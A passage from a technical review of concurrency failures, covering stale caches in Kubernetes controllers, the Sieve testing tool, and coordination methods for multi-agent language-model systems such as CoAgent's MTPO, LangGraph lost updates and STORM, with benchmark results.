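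These filters bias the results in known directions. Dropping minor tickets makes the remaining failures look more severe. Silent failures are probably underrepresented, because an owner who finds a missing record months later may never connect it to a delayed message. The mix of bug types also varies widely between systems, so it would be a mistake to apply a figure like 64% to agents. In MapReduce, bugs from messages arriving in the wrong order outnumbered bugs from messages interrupting an operation by about six to one, while in ZooKeeper the ratio was one to two.

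Neither sample can be used to calculate a failure rate, because bug trackers don't record the number of hours or operations in which the fault could have occurred. Alquraan and colleagues cite studies of production networks in which partitions happened as often as once a week, but that is how often the fault occurred, not how often software failed as a result. The reports do show that these bugs get past normal testing. At least 46% of the bugs in the *TaxDC* sample were found in deployment and 10% in failed unit tests, with no clear record for the rest.

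### How a Kubernetes controller sees its cluster

Kubernetes, open-source software that runs programs on a cluster of machines, is the conventional system that most resembles a team of agents. Lyu and colleagues ran their language-model agents on a Kubernetes cluster. Many separate programs called controllers make the system's decisions. Each controller observes part of the cluster, compares it with a goal such as "three copies of this web server", and acts to correct any difference. This cycle is called reconciliation. Controllers mostly interact through a shared record of the cluster. One controller changes the record, and another detects the change and reacts.

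The data store etcd holds the authoritative record. Controllers reach it through API servers, which keep their own copies of the data, and each controller usually keeps another copy, its cache, in memory. To fill the cache, a controller opens a watch, which is a stream of notices about every change to the objects it tracks. Each notice carries a resource version, a number that identifies the state of the record after the change. The controller reads from its cache but sends its changes through an API server to etcd.

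A controller therefore changes the live record based on a copy that may be out of date. Kubernetes' *KEP-5647* (2025), a design proposal for handling stale caches, explains that a notice of a change may take milliseconds, seconds or even minutes to arrive, and that operators could not tell a normal delay from a controller that had fallen dangerously far behind. Reading the live record every time would avoid the problem, but thousands of such reads would overload the store, so developers use them selectively. An agent's context is a similar cache, but usually no watch updates it.

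### A live database deleted on an old view

*Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a five-step failure caused by a bug in a controller that the company Percona made to manage MongoDB databases. Kubernetes marks an object for deletion by adding a deletion timestamp, which gives controllers time to clean up. The Percona controller waited for this mark and then deleted the database's pods (the running programs) and its storage volumes.

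1. A user deletes a database. The controller sees the deletion timestamp and removes the pods and volumes, as it should.
2. The user creates a new database with the same name. Kubernetes gives it a new unique identifier, and the controller sets it up.
3. The controller's connection moves to another API server. This can happen after a failure or when the system rebalances its load.
4. The second API server is behind. Its copy still shows the old database with the deletion timestamp.
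5. The controller finds a database of that name marked for deletion and deletes all its pods and volumes. Those now belong to the new database, so the user loses a running service and its data.

Sun and colleagues call this "time travel", because the controller reads a state it had already processed. Everything the controller read had once been true, and its rule for handling deletions was correct, but it identified the database by name. Comparing unique identifiers would have shown that the deletion mark belonged to a different database. Kubernetes also lets a controller attach a precondition to a write, which makes the write fail if the object is no longer the one it was meant for. Many controllers did not use identifiers and preconditions adequately.

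An agent can make the same mistake with any name that people reuse, such as a file path, a code branch or "the staging server". If a message included a permanent identifier as well as the name, the receiver could check whether the name still refers to the same thing.

### How Sieve forces such bugs to appear

Sun and colleagues built a tool called Sieve that deliberately produces these situations. It first runs a controller through a normal task, such as deleting and recreating a database, and records every notice the controller receives and every change it makes. It then searches the recording for a notice that led to a deletion and a later notice that the same object exists again. Replaying the first notice after the second could delete the recreated object.

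For each pair, Sieve runs the task again with two API servers. It freezes one just after the first notice, lets the controller continue with the other until the object exists again, and then connects the controller to the frozen server. Afterwards it unfreezes the server, so the old view lasts only briefly. Testing every combination for the MongoDB controller would have taken more than 140,000 runs. Sieve reduced this to 584, mainly by skipping notices that didn't affect what the controller did.

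The tool can also crash a controller halfway through a series of changes, or hold back notices so that the controller never sees a brief intermediate state. Tests of ten popular controllers found 46 new bugs.

| What the controller faced | Example | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| An old state | The MongoDB controller deletes a live database | 19 |
| A half-finished change after a crash | A RabbitMQ controller never finishes enlarging a volume | 11 |
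| A missed intermediate state | A Cassandra controller never deletes unused storage | 7 |
| Other faults that came up during the tests | A controller assumes that a list always has the same order | 9 |

The Cassandra bug is almost the reverse of the MongoDB one. The controller deleted a volume only if it saw the matching pod marked for deletion. When it missed that notice, it never deleted the volume, although its cache showed a volume with no pod. Kubernetes guidance is to base decisions on the current state and not on having seen every change, because some notices will always go missing. This is sensible advice for agents too, but it only works if the state they look at is current.

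Developers confirmed 35 of the bugs and had fixed 22 by publication. For two bugs, Sieve showed that the first fix was incomplete. Only eight of the 227 failed tests were false alarms. As evidence about real operation, these results have a different limitation from bug reports, because Sieve created the conditions itself. The 19 stale-state bugs show that mature controllers mishandle old views, but not how often a live cluster produces such views. The MongoDB failure requires a reused name, a change of connection and a lagging server in close succession, which may be rare.

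### Why ordinary tests miss them

All ten controllers had extensive tests, and some of those tests included faults. The tests missed so many bugs partly because the period in which a fault triggers a bug can be very short. Sieve found a bug in a controller for the data-flow system NiFi that appears only if the controller crashes between two particular changes, about 0.7 milliseconds apart, in a task lasting 440 seconds. A test that crashed the controller at one random moment would hit that gap about once in 630,000 attempts. Sieve hits it every time because it waits for the first change and then triggers the crash.

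The other reason is that most failures are hard to notice. Only five of the 46 bugs left an error in the logs, and developers' tests usually check only a few values chosen in advance. The MongoDB controller came with 71 tests, but none checked for the security certificate, without which the database fell back to insecure communication. Sieve exposed 28 bugs by comparing the whole final state with that of an undisturbed run.

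Even that comparison can miss a fault that repairs itself. A controller for the database XtraDB read an old setting and deleted the proxy that routes customers' requests, then read the current setting and created the proxy again. The final state was correct, but customers lost service in between. Sieve detected the fault because the proxy was created twice and deleted once, whereas in the normal run it was created only once. Counting such operations exposed another 17 bugs. A test for agents that grades only the final result would also miss this kind of fault.

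Sieve ignores values that change randomly from run to run, has access only to what Kubernetes records about a program, and tests only the tasks its user supplies.

### What Kubernetes changed in 2025 and 2026

The Kubernetes project began addressing stale caches as a general problem in October 2025. *PRR Exception Request for KEP-5647* (2025), a message asking the release team to include the work, reported that such issues had occurred in production. Kubernetes (2026) announced the first result with version 1.36 in April. Four built-in controllers that manage pods now have a freshness check, which is on by default.

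The check applies to the controller's own changes. Suppose a controller should keep three copies of a program running and its cache shows two. It creates a third, and the API server returns resource version 880 for that change. If the cache has only reached version 874 when the controller next reads it, the cache still shows two copies, and the controller may create a fourth. Under the new rule, the controller stores the number 880 and compares it with the newest version in its cache before it acts. If the cache is behind, the controller makes no change and puts the job back in its queue, with a longer wait before each retry. It can continue with its other jobs in the meantime.

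Kubernetes chose to have the controller wait rather than redo the work or alert a person. This makes sense for a cache that normally catches up within moments. But Kubernetes acknowledges in the proposal that an error in the check could stop a controller from ever returning to a job. An agent that waited like this would need a limit after which it escalates.

The check also misses some stale caches, because a cache can include the controller's own last change and still lack a more recent one by someone else. The controller keeps the numbers only in memory, so it loses them when it restarts, and according to the proposal, restarts need further work. Percona's controller would have had to adopt the check separately, and the check would have helped only if the controller had already changed something for the new database and had not restarted since. Comparing identifiers would fix that bug more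 directly.

For riskier actions, the proposal adds a live read. One built-in controller watches the leases that machines use to show they are still working, and an old cache can make a healthy machine's lease appear to have expired. The controller would read the lease directly before reacting and, if its cache was behind, wait for it to catch up. The proposal requires this protection before the feature counts as finished. Agents could reasonably do the same, using quick version comparisons for routine steps and reading the current record directly before doing anything disruptive.

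Version 1.36 also counts how often a controller skips a job because its cache is behind. Operators could divide that count by the total number of jobs to get a rate, which bug reports can't provide. The rate would measure how often a controller was about to act without having seen its own last change, though many of those actions would have been harmless.

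## Two agents repairing one cluster: correct steps, wrong result

Language-model agents can fail on a Kubernetes cluster in much the same way as the controllers do. Lyu and colleagues recorded such a failure in their June 2026 paper introducing CoAgent, a system for coordinating agents. They traced two agents working on a live cluster, then repeated the same two tasks with different methods of keeping the agents from interfering with each other.

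### A bad image copied just before the repair

A faulty update has left three services, named geo, profile and reservation, with the wrong image (the packaged program that Kubernetes runs). The repair agent must find every affected deployment (the record of which image a service runs and in how many copies) and restore the right image. The release agent has the unrelated job of preparing a canary, a trial version of geo that will take a small share of customer traffic at the next release. The canary must use the same image as geo.

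| Time | Step | State of the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4.5 s | The repair agent lists the deployments and finds three with the wrong image | Three bad images |
| 4.5 s | The release agent reads geo's image | Three bad images |
| 6.1 s | The release agent creates the canary with the image it read | Four bad images |
| 8.2 s | The repair agent corrects the three deployments on its list | One bad image, in the canary |

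Both agents reported success. The canary starts with no running copies, so no alarm goes off until the release sends customers to it. The repair agent's final check listed the canary, but the agent judged that it was not part of the incident.

The exact times are uncertain, because elsewhere the paper puts the repair of geo at 15.7 seconds, in a run it describes as identical to the uncoordinated one for the first 15 seconds. The events occur in the same order in both accounts, and the failure depends only on that order.

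### Why no serial order gives this result

If the repair agent had finished before the release agent started, the release agent would have copied the correct image. If the release agent had gone first, the repair agent would have found and corrected four bad images. The canary would have ended up with the right image in either order, so the actual result was not serializable.

Database theory has a test for whether interleaved steps are equivalent to running the agents one at a time. If one agent reads something and another then changes it, the reader must come first in any equivalent serial order. The release agent read geo's image before the repair agent changed it, so the release agent must come first. But the repair agent listed the deployments before the release agent added one, so the repair agent must also come first, and no serial order can satisfy both conditions.

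A common precaution is to divide the writes so that no two agents change the same thing. Lyu and colleagues give the example of Claude Code's agent teams, where agents are instructed to work on separate files. The two agents on the cluster already followed this rule, because one changed only existing deployments and the other only created a new one. The failure came from what they read. The requirement that the canary match geo also involved one object from each agent's share, so neither agent could guarantee it by managing only its own objects.

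Checking only that the fact behind each write was still current would not have helped either. When the release agent created the canary, geo's image was still what the agent had read. Geo also still had the bad image when the repair agent corrected it. The only outdated information at the time of a write was the repair agent's list of deployments, which lacked the canary. A check would have had to cover that list as well as the three deployments the agent was about to change.

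### The cost of locking and restarting

Both classical methods prevented the failure, but they took longer than running the agents one after the other, which took 50.2 seconds.

Under two-phase locking, an agent holds every lock until its task ends. Several agents can share a lock for reading an object, but an agent that needs to change the object must wait until no other agent holds any lock on it. Both agents began by reading widely. The release agent then needed to add a deployment to the list that the repair agent had locked, and the repair agent needed to change geo, which the release agent had locked. At about 16 seconds they were deadlocked, each waiting for the other. To break the deadlock, the system cancelled the release agent's work and released its locks. When that agent started again, its first read had to wait for the repair agent to finish. In all, the release agent waited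 about 21 seconds and did its whole task twice, and the run took 53.1 seconds.

Optimistic control let both agents run without waiting and checked for conflicts at the end. The release agent had first surveyed the whole cluster, so all three repairs conflicted with its reads, although only geo's image mattered for the canary. The system rejected the release agent's work, discarding about 32 seconds of it, and didn't indicate which change mattered. The agent had to survey the cluster and build the canary again, which brought the total to 63.7 seconds.

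### Why notifying everyone can loop forever

Lyu and colleagues propose telling an agent what has changed and letting it repair only the affected part of its work. For the canary, a single command that replaces the image would be enough. The simplest version, which notifies every agent whenever something it has read changes, may never finish.

Suppose x and y both start at 16. Agent 1 must set x to half of y, and agent 2 must set y to half of x. If agent 1 runs first, the result is x = 8 and y = 4; if agent 2 runs first, the result is x = 4 and y = 8. If they run together, both read 16 and write 8. Each is then notified that the number it read has changed, so both write 4, then 2, then 1, and so on. Each correction is right for the value the agent just received but makes the other agent's result wrong.

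CoAgent's protocol, Monotonic Trajectory Pre-Order (MTPO), prevents the loop by fixing an order for the agents before they start. They still run at the same time, but each agent receives notices only from agents earlier in the order. If agent 1 is first, it writes x = 8 and receives no notices of changes to y. Agent 2 may at first write y = 8, but it then receives the new value of x, corrects y to 4 and stops. The result is the same as if agent 1 had finished before agent 2 began.

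### How MTPO keeps to the fixed order

Software between the agents and the cluster handles every tool call. Each tool must declare which objects it reads and changes, so the software can identify which agents a change affects.

The software filters reads so that an agent sees changes made by agents before it in the order, but not by those after it. If the repair agent comes first, its lists leave out the canary even after the canary exists. The software can answer such a read from a saved copy or from a recorded earlier result. If neither is practical, it temporarily undoes the later agents' changes, performs the read, and notifies those agents so they can decide whether to repeat their work.

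A live cluster has no private draft to hold writes, so they take effect immediately and may land in the wrong order. Suppose a price is 400 euros, and one agent should set it to 500 and then a second agent should add 10%. If the second agent acts first, the price becomes 440. When the first agent's write arrives, the software returns the price to 400, sets it to 500 and adds the 10% again, which gives 550. If the second agent had instead set the price to 450, the software would record the first agent's write but leave the price at 450, because the second agent's write would have replaced 500 anyway.

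Every tool that changes something must come with an undo action, which the software has to prepare before the tool runs. Before a tool deletes a database, for example, the software saves the structure and contents, because nothing could reconstruct them afterwards.

Some actions, such as payments and emails to outsiders, cannot be undone. CoAgent refuses them until every agent earlier in the order has finished, then tells the waiting agent it may proceed. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) tested a similar rule in *Atomix*, using a real mail and web-message receiver. They made 500 attempts to send messages that should never have gone out, for instance because a later step failed or a reading had become stale. Their system held each message until the work behind it was settled, and none got out. A system that sent messages immediately and tried to compensate afterwards let out 400.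 When they mislabelled the email tool, so that their own system did not hold its messages, 300 got out. Someone therefore has to label every irreversible tool correctly.

In the canary case under MTPO, the software notified the release agent as soon as the repair agent corrected geo. The release agent reread geo, concluded that only the canary's image was wrong, and replaced it. It finished 6.4 seconds after the correction, compared with about 29 seconds for the restart under optimistic control.

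| Method | Total time | Canary correct? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Yes |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | No |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Yes |
| Optimistic control with restart | 63.7 s | Yes |
| Notices and repair (MTPO) | 32.8 s | Yes |

With notification, the agents took only one second longer than they did without coordination, but they used 20% more tokens (the units of text that models process and providers bill for) than when they ran in turn.

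### Results on ten pairs of tasks

Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten pairs of tasks, running each pair ten times under each method. Five pairs came from WorkBench, a simulated office with email, calendars and customer records, and five from AIOpsLab, which sets repair tasks on a live cluster. A run counted as correct if its result matched the result of running the two agents one after the other, in either order. The table gives speed and token use relative to running the agents in turn.

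| Method | Correct results | Speed | Tokens | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 13% | about 1.5× | about the same | not handled |
| Two-phase locking | far more than 13% | 1.04× | substantially more | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Optimistic control with restart | far more than 13% | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per run |
| Notices and repair (MTPO) | about 5% below serial | 1.4× | 1.15× | repaired by the agents |

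These figures describe a hard case, because the tasks in both benchmarks are independent and the researchers wrote a second task for each pair specifically to create a conflict. Restarting compares poorly when nearly every run needs it. If only one pair in 20 clashed, and each clash meant repeating one of the two tasks, restarts would add about 2.5% to the total work, which may be less work than building an undo action for every tool.

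The sample is also small. With ten runs per pair, even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. No run had more than two agents, and every agent used the same inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 flash.

In five of the 100 MTPO runs, an agent received the notice but wrongly decided that it did not affect its task. The paper's proof that MTPO is serializable assumes that agents judge notices correctly, so the guarantee depends on the model's judgment. Such an error would also be hard to detect, because the agent still finishes and reports success. If agents misjudged 5% of relevant notices, a job with 20 of them would go wrong 64% of the time. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer of these errors, which is plausible, but they didn't test any on these pairs.

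Written rules could replace some of these judgments. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) gives the example of an agent about to refund 80 when its limit changes. If the new limit is 90, the refund can go ahead. If it is 50, or if somebody has already paid it, the system blocks the refund. A rule like this always compares the numbers correctly, but somebody has to think of the condition in advance.

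CoAgent also cannot track commands typed freely into a command line, so it uses an extra agent to build suitable tools on request. With those tools, agents solved 63 of 71 AIOpsLab tasks, compared with 45 for agents using the command line. Only one agent worked on each task, so this result isn't evidence for the coordination method. The researchers attribute the gain to the tool list, which gave agents useful hints about what to check.

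### Four hazards and the late correction

In a 2026 position paper, Yang and colleagues make the general case for treating such failures as problems of concurrency control, the methods that keep simultaneous tasks from interfering with one another. They argue that agent frameworks should detect conflicts, isolate agents from one another's unfinished work and control access to shared resources. Their claim covers agents that read or change shared state while they reason, and they accept that teams with separate inputs may have other bottlenecks.

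It describes four hazards: stale reads, lost updates, stale corrections (an agent starts on a plan before a correction arrives), and mismatches between messages and actions. In a game such as Minecraft, an agent may act on a message about what a teammate intends to build even though another player has already changed the site.

When a correction is stale, an agent has the same choices as when a fact changes. It can start again, repair the affected work or carry on. *Revisable by Design* (2026) tested these choices by changing the instructions while an agent was working. Starting again wasted about 10 to 16 actions, while selective repair wasted fewer than one. But starting again gave better results for four of the five kinds of change, and repair scored higher only when the user added something. When the user cancelled a requirement, for example, starting again scored 3.46 for quality and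 repair scored 2.94. Carrying on with the new instruction in view did worst when the change tightened a limit, because the agent had already taken actions that broke the new limit.

*REVISE* (2026) found a similar saving without a loss of accuracy. In an application with ten steps, selective repair needed an average of 4.4 model calls after a correction, compared with 10 for a full restart, and all 288 runs produced the result that the latest instructions required. The method needs a detailed record of which step used which input, and in the 48 cases without one, it had to restart completely. The quality of selective repair therefore probably depends on how well the system can trace what a correction affects.

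The evidence in the position paper is weaker. Yang and colleagues report that 37.2% of failures in one benchmark were answers submitted too early, and they attribute these to a missing synchronization step. An agent could also answer too early because it wrongly judges that it has enough information. They acknowledge that they discuss the trade-offs between methods only qualitatively. They also reply to four objections, which can now be tested using other studies.

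### Would better models be enough?

Yang and colleagues reply that conflicts become almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good the model. This follows if every pair of agents has a fixed chance of clashing. At 2% per pair, the chance of at least one clash is 60% with ten agents and 98% with 20. But the chance per pair depends on the model. A faster model leaves less time for facts to change, and a more careful one may read them again before it acts.

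Lyu and colleagues likewise write that no stronger model would have acted differently in the canary case. That seems too strong, because the repair agent saw the canary in its closing check, and a better model might have compared the canary's image with the one it had just removed everywhere else. But careful checking can't catch every change. A release agent that reads geo again before reporting success will still miss a repair that happens one second later, unless something notifies it.

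*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested models on the dining philosophers problem. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs two forks to eat. If everyone picks up one fork and waits, nobody eats. When the agents moved simultaneously without exchanging messages, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents choosing moves at random deadlocked in only 13%. A single round of messages hardly helped, but three rounds before each move brought Gemini's deadlocks down to zero in 20 games, as did telling agents in odd and even seats to start with different forks.

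The choice of model and a simple rule both made a large difference. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better without help. The study also shows that more agents do not always mean more conflict, since doubling the number at the table to ten reduced Gemini's deadlocks to 10%.

### Would ordinary database methods be enough?

Ordinary database methods, such as locks and transactions, can work very well when everything an agent's action depends on is in the database. The position paper is therefore only partly right that agents are too unpredictable, and their reasoning too expensive, for these methods to work unchanged. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested 16 kinds of operation on a PostgreSQL database and changed the data between the agent's read and its write. Without a check, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe. A version check, a check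 of the conditions that make the action safe, and PostgreSQL's serializable transactions each reduced this to zero in 3,520 attempts.

The version check unnecessarily blocked 80% of the writes that followed a harmless change, while the condition check blocked none of them. But the condition check missed all five additional hazards that lay outside its written conditions.

How long a lock lasts also matters. Mohammadi and colleagues had four agents work on the same orders. Holding a lock for the whole task prevented all violations but made agents wait. Holding it for only one tool call at a time barely reduced violations, from an average of 4.97 per run without any lock to 4.91, because the agents read in one call, planned, and wrote in another.

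Handovers in a pipeline can bypass a database's conflict checks. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) tested snapshot isolation, a standard method that gives each operation a consistent view of the data and checks for conflicts when the operation writes. In three failed sessions, one agent read a ticket and passed it on, and then the agent that had written the ticket changed it. Snapshot isolation did not check for a conflict because the agent that passed the ticket on had written nothing to the database.

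Other facts are not in the database. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that relies on a supplier's certificate. The issuer may revoke the certificate while the agent is reasoning, but the file stays the same and passes every integrity check. A serializable database transaction would still accept the order.

### Would existing team tools or eventual agreement be enough?

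Software teams already use separate branches and automated tests to manage simultaneous work. Yang and colleagues call these a useful start but argue that agents also need clear rules for isolating, checking and undoing work. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared separate working copies with a shared one. In the shared copy, the system rejected a write if any file the agent had read had since changed, and returned the current version of the target file so that the agent could try again. With Sonnet 4.6, agents scored 82.5 on a programming benchmark using the shared copy and 63.8 using separate copies.

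That result also suggests that rejecting stale work need not mean redoing much of it, because the agent repeated only one edit and kept the rest of its reasoning. But a single agent scored 66.4, higher than the team with separate copies. With the two other models tested, a single agent beat even the shared-copy team.

Yang and colleagues argue that temporary disagreement between copies of the data can do harm even if the copies eventually match, because matching copies can still be wrong. Some data types guarantee a match by merging changes in a way that gives every copy the same result. In the canary example, the two agents changed different objects, so their changes would merge without conflict, and every copy would show the canary with the bad image.

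*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) tested such data types in 600 programming runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, half of them with agents working in parallel. The copies matched every time, but the code still sometimes had problems such as duplicate declarations and mismatched types. The paper estimates, from an inspection of 60 runs, that 5 to 10% of runs had such conflicts. It also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which can't average to 5 to 10%, so the study shows that these conflicts occur but not how often.

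## A silently lost update and the checks that prevent it

In May 2026 somebody reported a bug in ByteDance's agent application deer-flow. A to-do list was visible while the agents worked and disappeared when they finished. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, reproduced the bug with the project's own code.

deer-flow uses LangGraph, a framework in which each step of a job updates named fields in a shared state. One step had filled the to-do field. A later step sent a partial update in which that field had the value None, Python's marker for "nothing here". By default, LangGraph replaces a field's old value with the newest one, so None replaced the list. LangGraph does raise an error when two steps write the same field in the same round, but these writes came in different rounds, and each was valid by itself.

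The fix was a reducer, a function that combines an update with the existing value. In Khan's test with two to-do items, the default rule lost both, while deer-flow's reducer kept both. The reducer then clashed with a ready-made component that declared the same field with a different type, but removing the reducer brought the bug back. Both components have to use the same definition of the field.

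A version check might not have caught this bug. The later step ran after the list was complete, so it could have held the latest version number and still sent None. Khan also describes a case where timing did matter. Letta, a system that gives agents long-term memory, lets several agents share one block of text, and its documentation warns that simultaneous edits can be lost. Khan asked four agents at once to read a shared plan and add the next step. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared, as would happen if only the last write in each round survived. A version check would have rejected three of the four writes in each round, and those agents could have tried again.

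Nobody knows how common silently lost updates are. Khan found 34 outside projects whose bug reports or code changes mention LangGraph's error for simultaneous writes, but a silent loss leaves no error message to search for.

### When a value changes during generation

In a lost update, two agents write to the same place. Khan mainly studies a broader fault called stale generation, in which an agent may write its work somewhere other than the record it read. Suppose an agent reads the value v from a record at time t₁ and commits its work at time t₃. Stale generation occurs if another agent writes a different value to that record at some time t₂, where t₁ < t₂ < t₃.

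Khan illustrates this with an invented travel booking. A flight agent reads "14 June" from the shared trip record and spends several seconds drafting a reservation. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The flight agent then books 14 June. The booking contradicts the trip record, even though no component has failed.

When the agent commits the flight booking, the check has to confirm that the date the agent read is still current. Checking only the booking record would not help, because nobody else has changed it. Giving the agent a consistent snapshot of all the data when it reads would not help either, since "14 June" was correct then.

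The check must also come before the call to the airline. If the agent buys the ticket first and then tries to save the booking, rejecting the save protects the shared record but leaves the customer with the wrong ticket.

### Five levels of guarantee

Khan arranges four faults into five levels. Each level rules out everything the previous one does and adds one more fault.

| Level | Fault it newly rules out | Example from a travel booking |
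|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | |
| 1 | Stale generation | The agent books the old date |
| 2 | Keeping work based on a result that was later withdrawn | A hotel booking survives after a supervisor cancels the plan behind it |
| 3 | Actions taking effect in a different order from the one intended | The payment goes through before the seat reservation |
| 4 | Calling a tool that has changed or gone since the agent planned to use it | The operator removes the booking tool while the agent is drafting |

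The order is a practical choice. The four faults could be added in 24 orders, and Khan doesn't claim that a fault at a higher level is rarer or more serious.

Khan used Verus, a tool for proving properties of programs written in Rust, to check 274 statements. These establish that the fault detectors match their definitions exactly, and that at each level some coordination method rules out the faults in question. The proofs for level 1 cover programs that Khan also ran with live agents. The proofs for the higher levels cover models and small executable versions, which were tested less. All the proofs depend on Verus and the computer's basic locks working correctly.

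For level 2, Khan recorded 600 sessions in which a planner wrote a plan, an executor acted on it and a supervisor could then withdraw it. Supervisors withdrew 120 plans. In all 120 cases, work based on the withdrawn plan remained when there was no protection, and the level 2 program removed it. The proof already guaranteed that result. The difference between models is more informative, with Claude Haiku 4.5 withdrawing no plans and Llama 3.2 withdrawing 44.5% of them.

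The test for level 3 exposed a fault in LangGraph. When a model requests several tools in one turn, LangGraph starts them all at once, and each takes effect when it finishes. Khan gave models five tools that had to run in order, starting with creating a database and ending with opening it to live traffic. GPT-4o mini requested several tools at once in all 30 of its runs, and in 22 of them the effects came out of order. In some of those runs, the tools directed live traffic to a database that did not exist yet. LangGraph always listed the results in the order requested, so a developer reading the transcript would see nothing wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one tool at a time and never had the problem. Running the tools one after another removed the fault. The tools and their delays were simulated, so the 22 in 30 is weak evidence of how often this would happen in real deployments.

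### Would the agent have acted differently?

Khan's model assumes that an agent's input determines its output, although real agents are partly random. The proofs don't need this assumption, because they concern the reads and writes that were recorded. The assumption matters when interpreting a detection, because calling a stale read harmful implies that the agent would have acted differently if it had read the current value.

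Khan tested this by giving agents the same prompt again with only the outdated value replaced. In a controlled task where the agent assigned one of three priorities to a ticket, the decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. In recorded sessions, the effect depended on the agent's role:

- A reviewer assessing a document reached a different decision in all 43 cases.
- An engineer resolving a ticket did so in 18 of 33.
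- An editor writing a definition from scratch did so in none of 100.

In every recorded session, the agent read a field before anyone had filled it, so the sessions show the effect of missing information more than of outdated information. Another model judged whether the free-text answers differed in substance, and a human who checked 60 of its verdicts agreed with 59.

Khan suggests using an agent's role to estimate how likely a stale read is to matter, and acting only when that likelihood is above some threshold. This would avoid pointless restarts for agents like the editor, but it would be risky for an agent whose role changes during a job. The estimate would also have to come from tests on that particular pipeline.

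### How often it happened, and what prevention cost

Khan ran 100 sessions with GPT-4o on each of three workloads, then repeated them with locks and with snapshot isolation, which checks for conflicts when an agent commits.

| Workload | No protection | Locks | Snapshot isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planner writes a plan, then an executor follows it | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| A reporter, a triager and an engineer handle a ticket | 35% | 0% | 3% |
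| An editor and a reviewer both read a document, then both write | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first and last workloads were designed as extremes, so their results were largely decided in advance. The 35% was not, but it reflects only one particular arrangement of three agents. The remaining 3% came from the handovers described earlier, which snapshot isolation does not check. A stricter setting closes this gap by also checking agents that only read.

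Two further tests show that the frequency of stale generation depends heavily on the pipeline's design. In six scenarios modeled on published example code, it occurred in 90 of 100 sessions where agents shared a workspace and in none of 500 where they did not. Khan also ran the detector on the failure data that Cemri and colleagues had collected, and found no stale generation in 600 traces. The detector could read only about half of the public data, and few of those traces had agents reading and then writing shared state. Even so, the result supports the earlier doubt that stale information causes most of what that survey calls "inter-agent misalignment".

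On GPT-4o, sessions with snapshot isolation cost about the same as unprotected ones, roughly a third of a cent or less. A more sensitive comparison of matched sessions showed that snapshot isolation used about 8% more tokens on the planning workload. Locks made the ticket workload 62% more expensive on GPT-4o and 124% more expensive on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but had little effect on the cost of the other two workloads.

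These figures don't include the work of redoing rejected operations. In the editing workload, both methods eliminated stale reviews by discarding the reviewer's contribution in every session, so a pipeline that needs the review would have to run it again. Khan measured the effect of such repetition separately by having up to 16 agents compete for the same data and redo rejected work. The percentage increase in token use was about 1.08 times the abort rate, so if a tenth of the operations had to be repeated, token use rose by about 11%.

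That relationship explains much of the difference from CoAgent, where Lyu and colleagues found that restarting used 83% more tokens than running the agents in turn. With 0.95 restarts per run, or about 0.48 per task, Khan's formula predicts about 51% more. The remaining gap may come from which tasks restarted or how much the agents read the second time.

The two studies hardly disagree about locking when compared against the same baseline. Lyu and colleagues compared it with running agents in turn, and Khan compared it with running them unprotected. Compared with unprotected agents, locking took about 44% longer in CoAgent's tests and about twice as long in Khan's ticket workload on Claude. So Yang and colleagues' objection that locks and restarts are too expensive for agents holds only when conflicts are frequent. They also propose interrupting a model as soon as something it relies on changes,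 so that it doesn't finish generating output that is bound to be rejected.

### STORM: a rejection that tells the agent what changed

An agent whose write is rejected can recover with less work if it learns what changed. STORM, the shared-workspace system that Liu and colleagues compared with separate working copies, gives every file a version counter and handles reads and writes made through the agents' file editor. The following example uses two invented files.

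1. Engineer A, an agent, reads `parser.py` at version 4 and `utils.py` at version 7. STORM records both.
2. Engineer B changes `utils.py`, which becomes version 8.
3. A submits a new `parser.py` and states that it is based on version 4.
4. STORM compares every file A has read with its current version. `parser.py` matches but `utils.py` does not, so STORM rejects the write.
5. The rejection contains the current text of `parser.py` and a list of the outdated files with their old and new version numbers. If `parser.py` itself had changed, A would also get a line-by-line comparison.
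6. A receives a short reservation on `parser.py`, revises its edit and submits it again. If STORM accepts it, `parser.py` becomes version 5.

The reservation prevents two agents from repeatedly invalidating each other's edits to the same file. It covers only the file being written, so another change to `utils.py` could still cause a second rejection.

Liu and colleagues tested STORM on 16 Python projects from which most of the working code had been removed, leaving the tests. A manager agent divided the work among up to four engineers. The table gives the percentage of all tests passed.

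| Model | One agent | Separate copies | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7 | 24.6 | 46.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 34.0 | 16.7 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.8 | 18.5 | 32.3 |

STORM scores highest in every row. In the previous section, a single agent scored higher than STORM with two of the models, but those scores counted every project equally. Here, a few large projects count for more because they contain most of the tests. With Qwen, the gain came mainly from one large project, babel, where the pass rate rose from 3.6% to 74.2%. On jinja, another large project, the pass rate fell from 98.8% to zero.

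The version check also accounts for less of the improvement than the headline scores suggest. Engineers had to put a short comment above each block of code they changed, giving their name and the block's purpose. Without these comments, Sonnet's score fell from 46.2 to 26.6, only two points above its score with separate copies. On the measure that counts projects equally, it fell from 82.5 to 70.9, still seven points above separate copies. The paper gives no error margins, so the two-point difference could be chance. The comments let an agent see what a colleague was trying to do, which seems to have helped at least as much as knowing from a version number that a file had changed.

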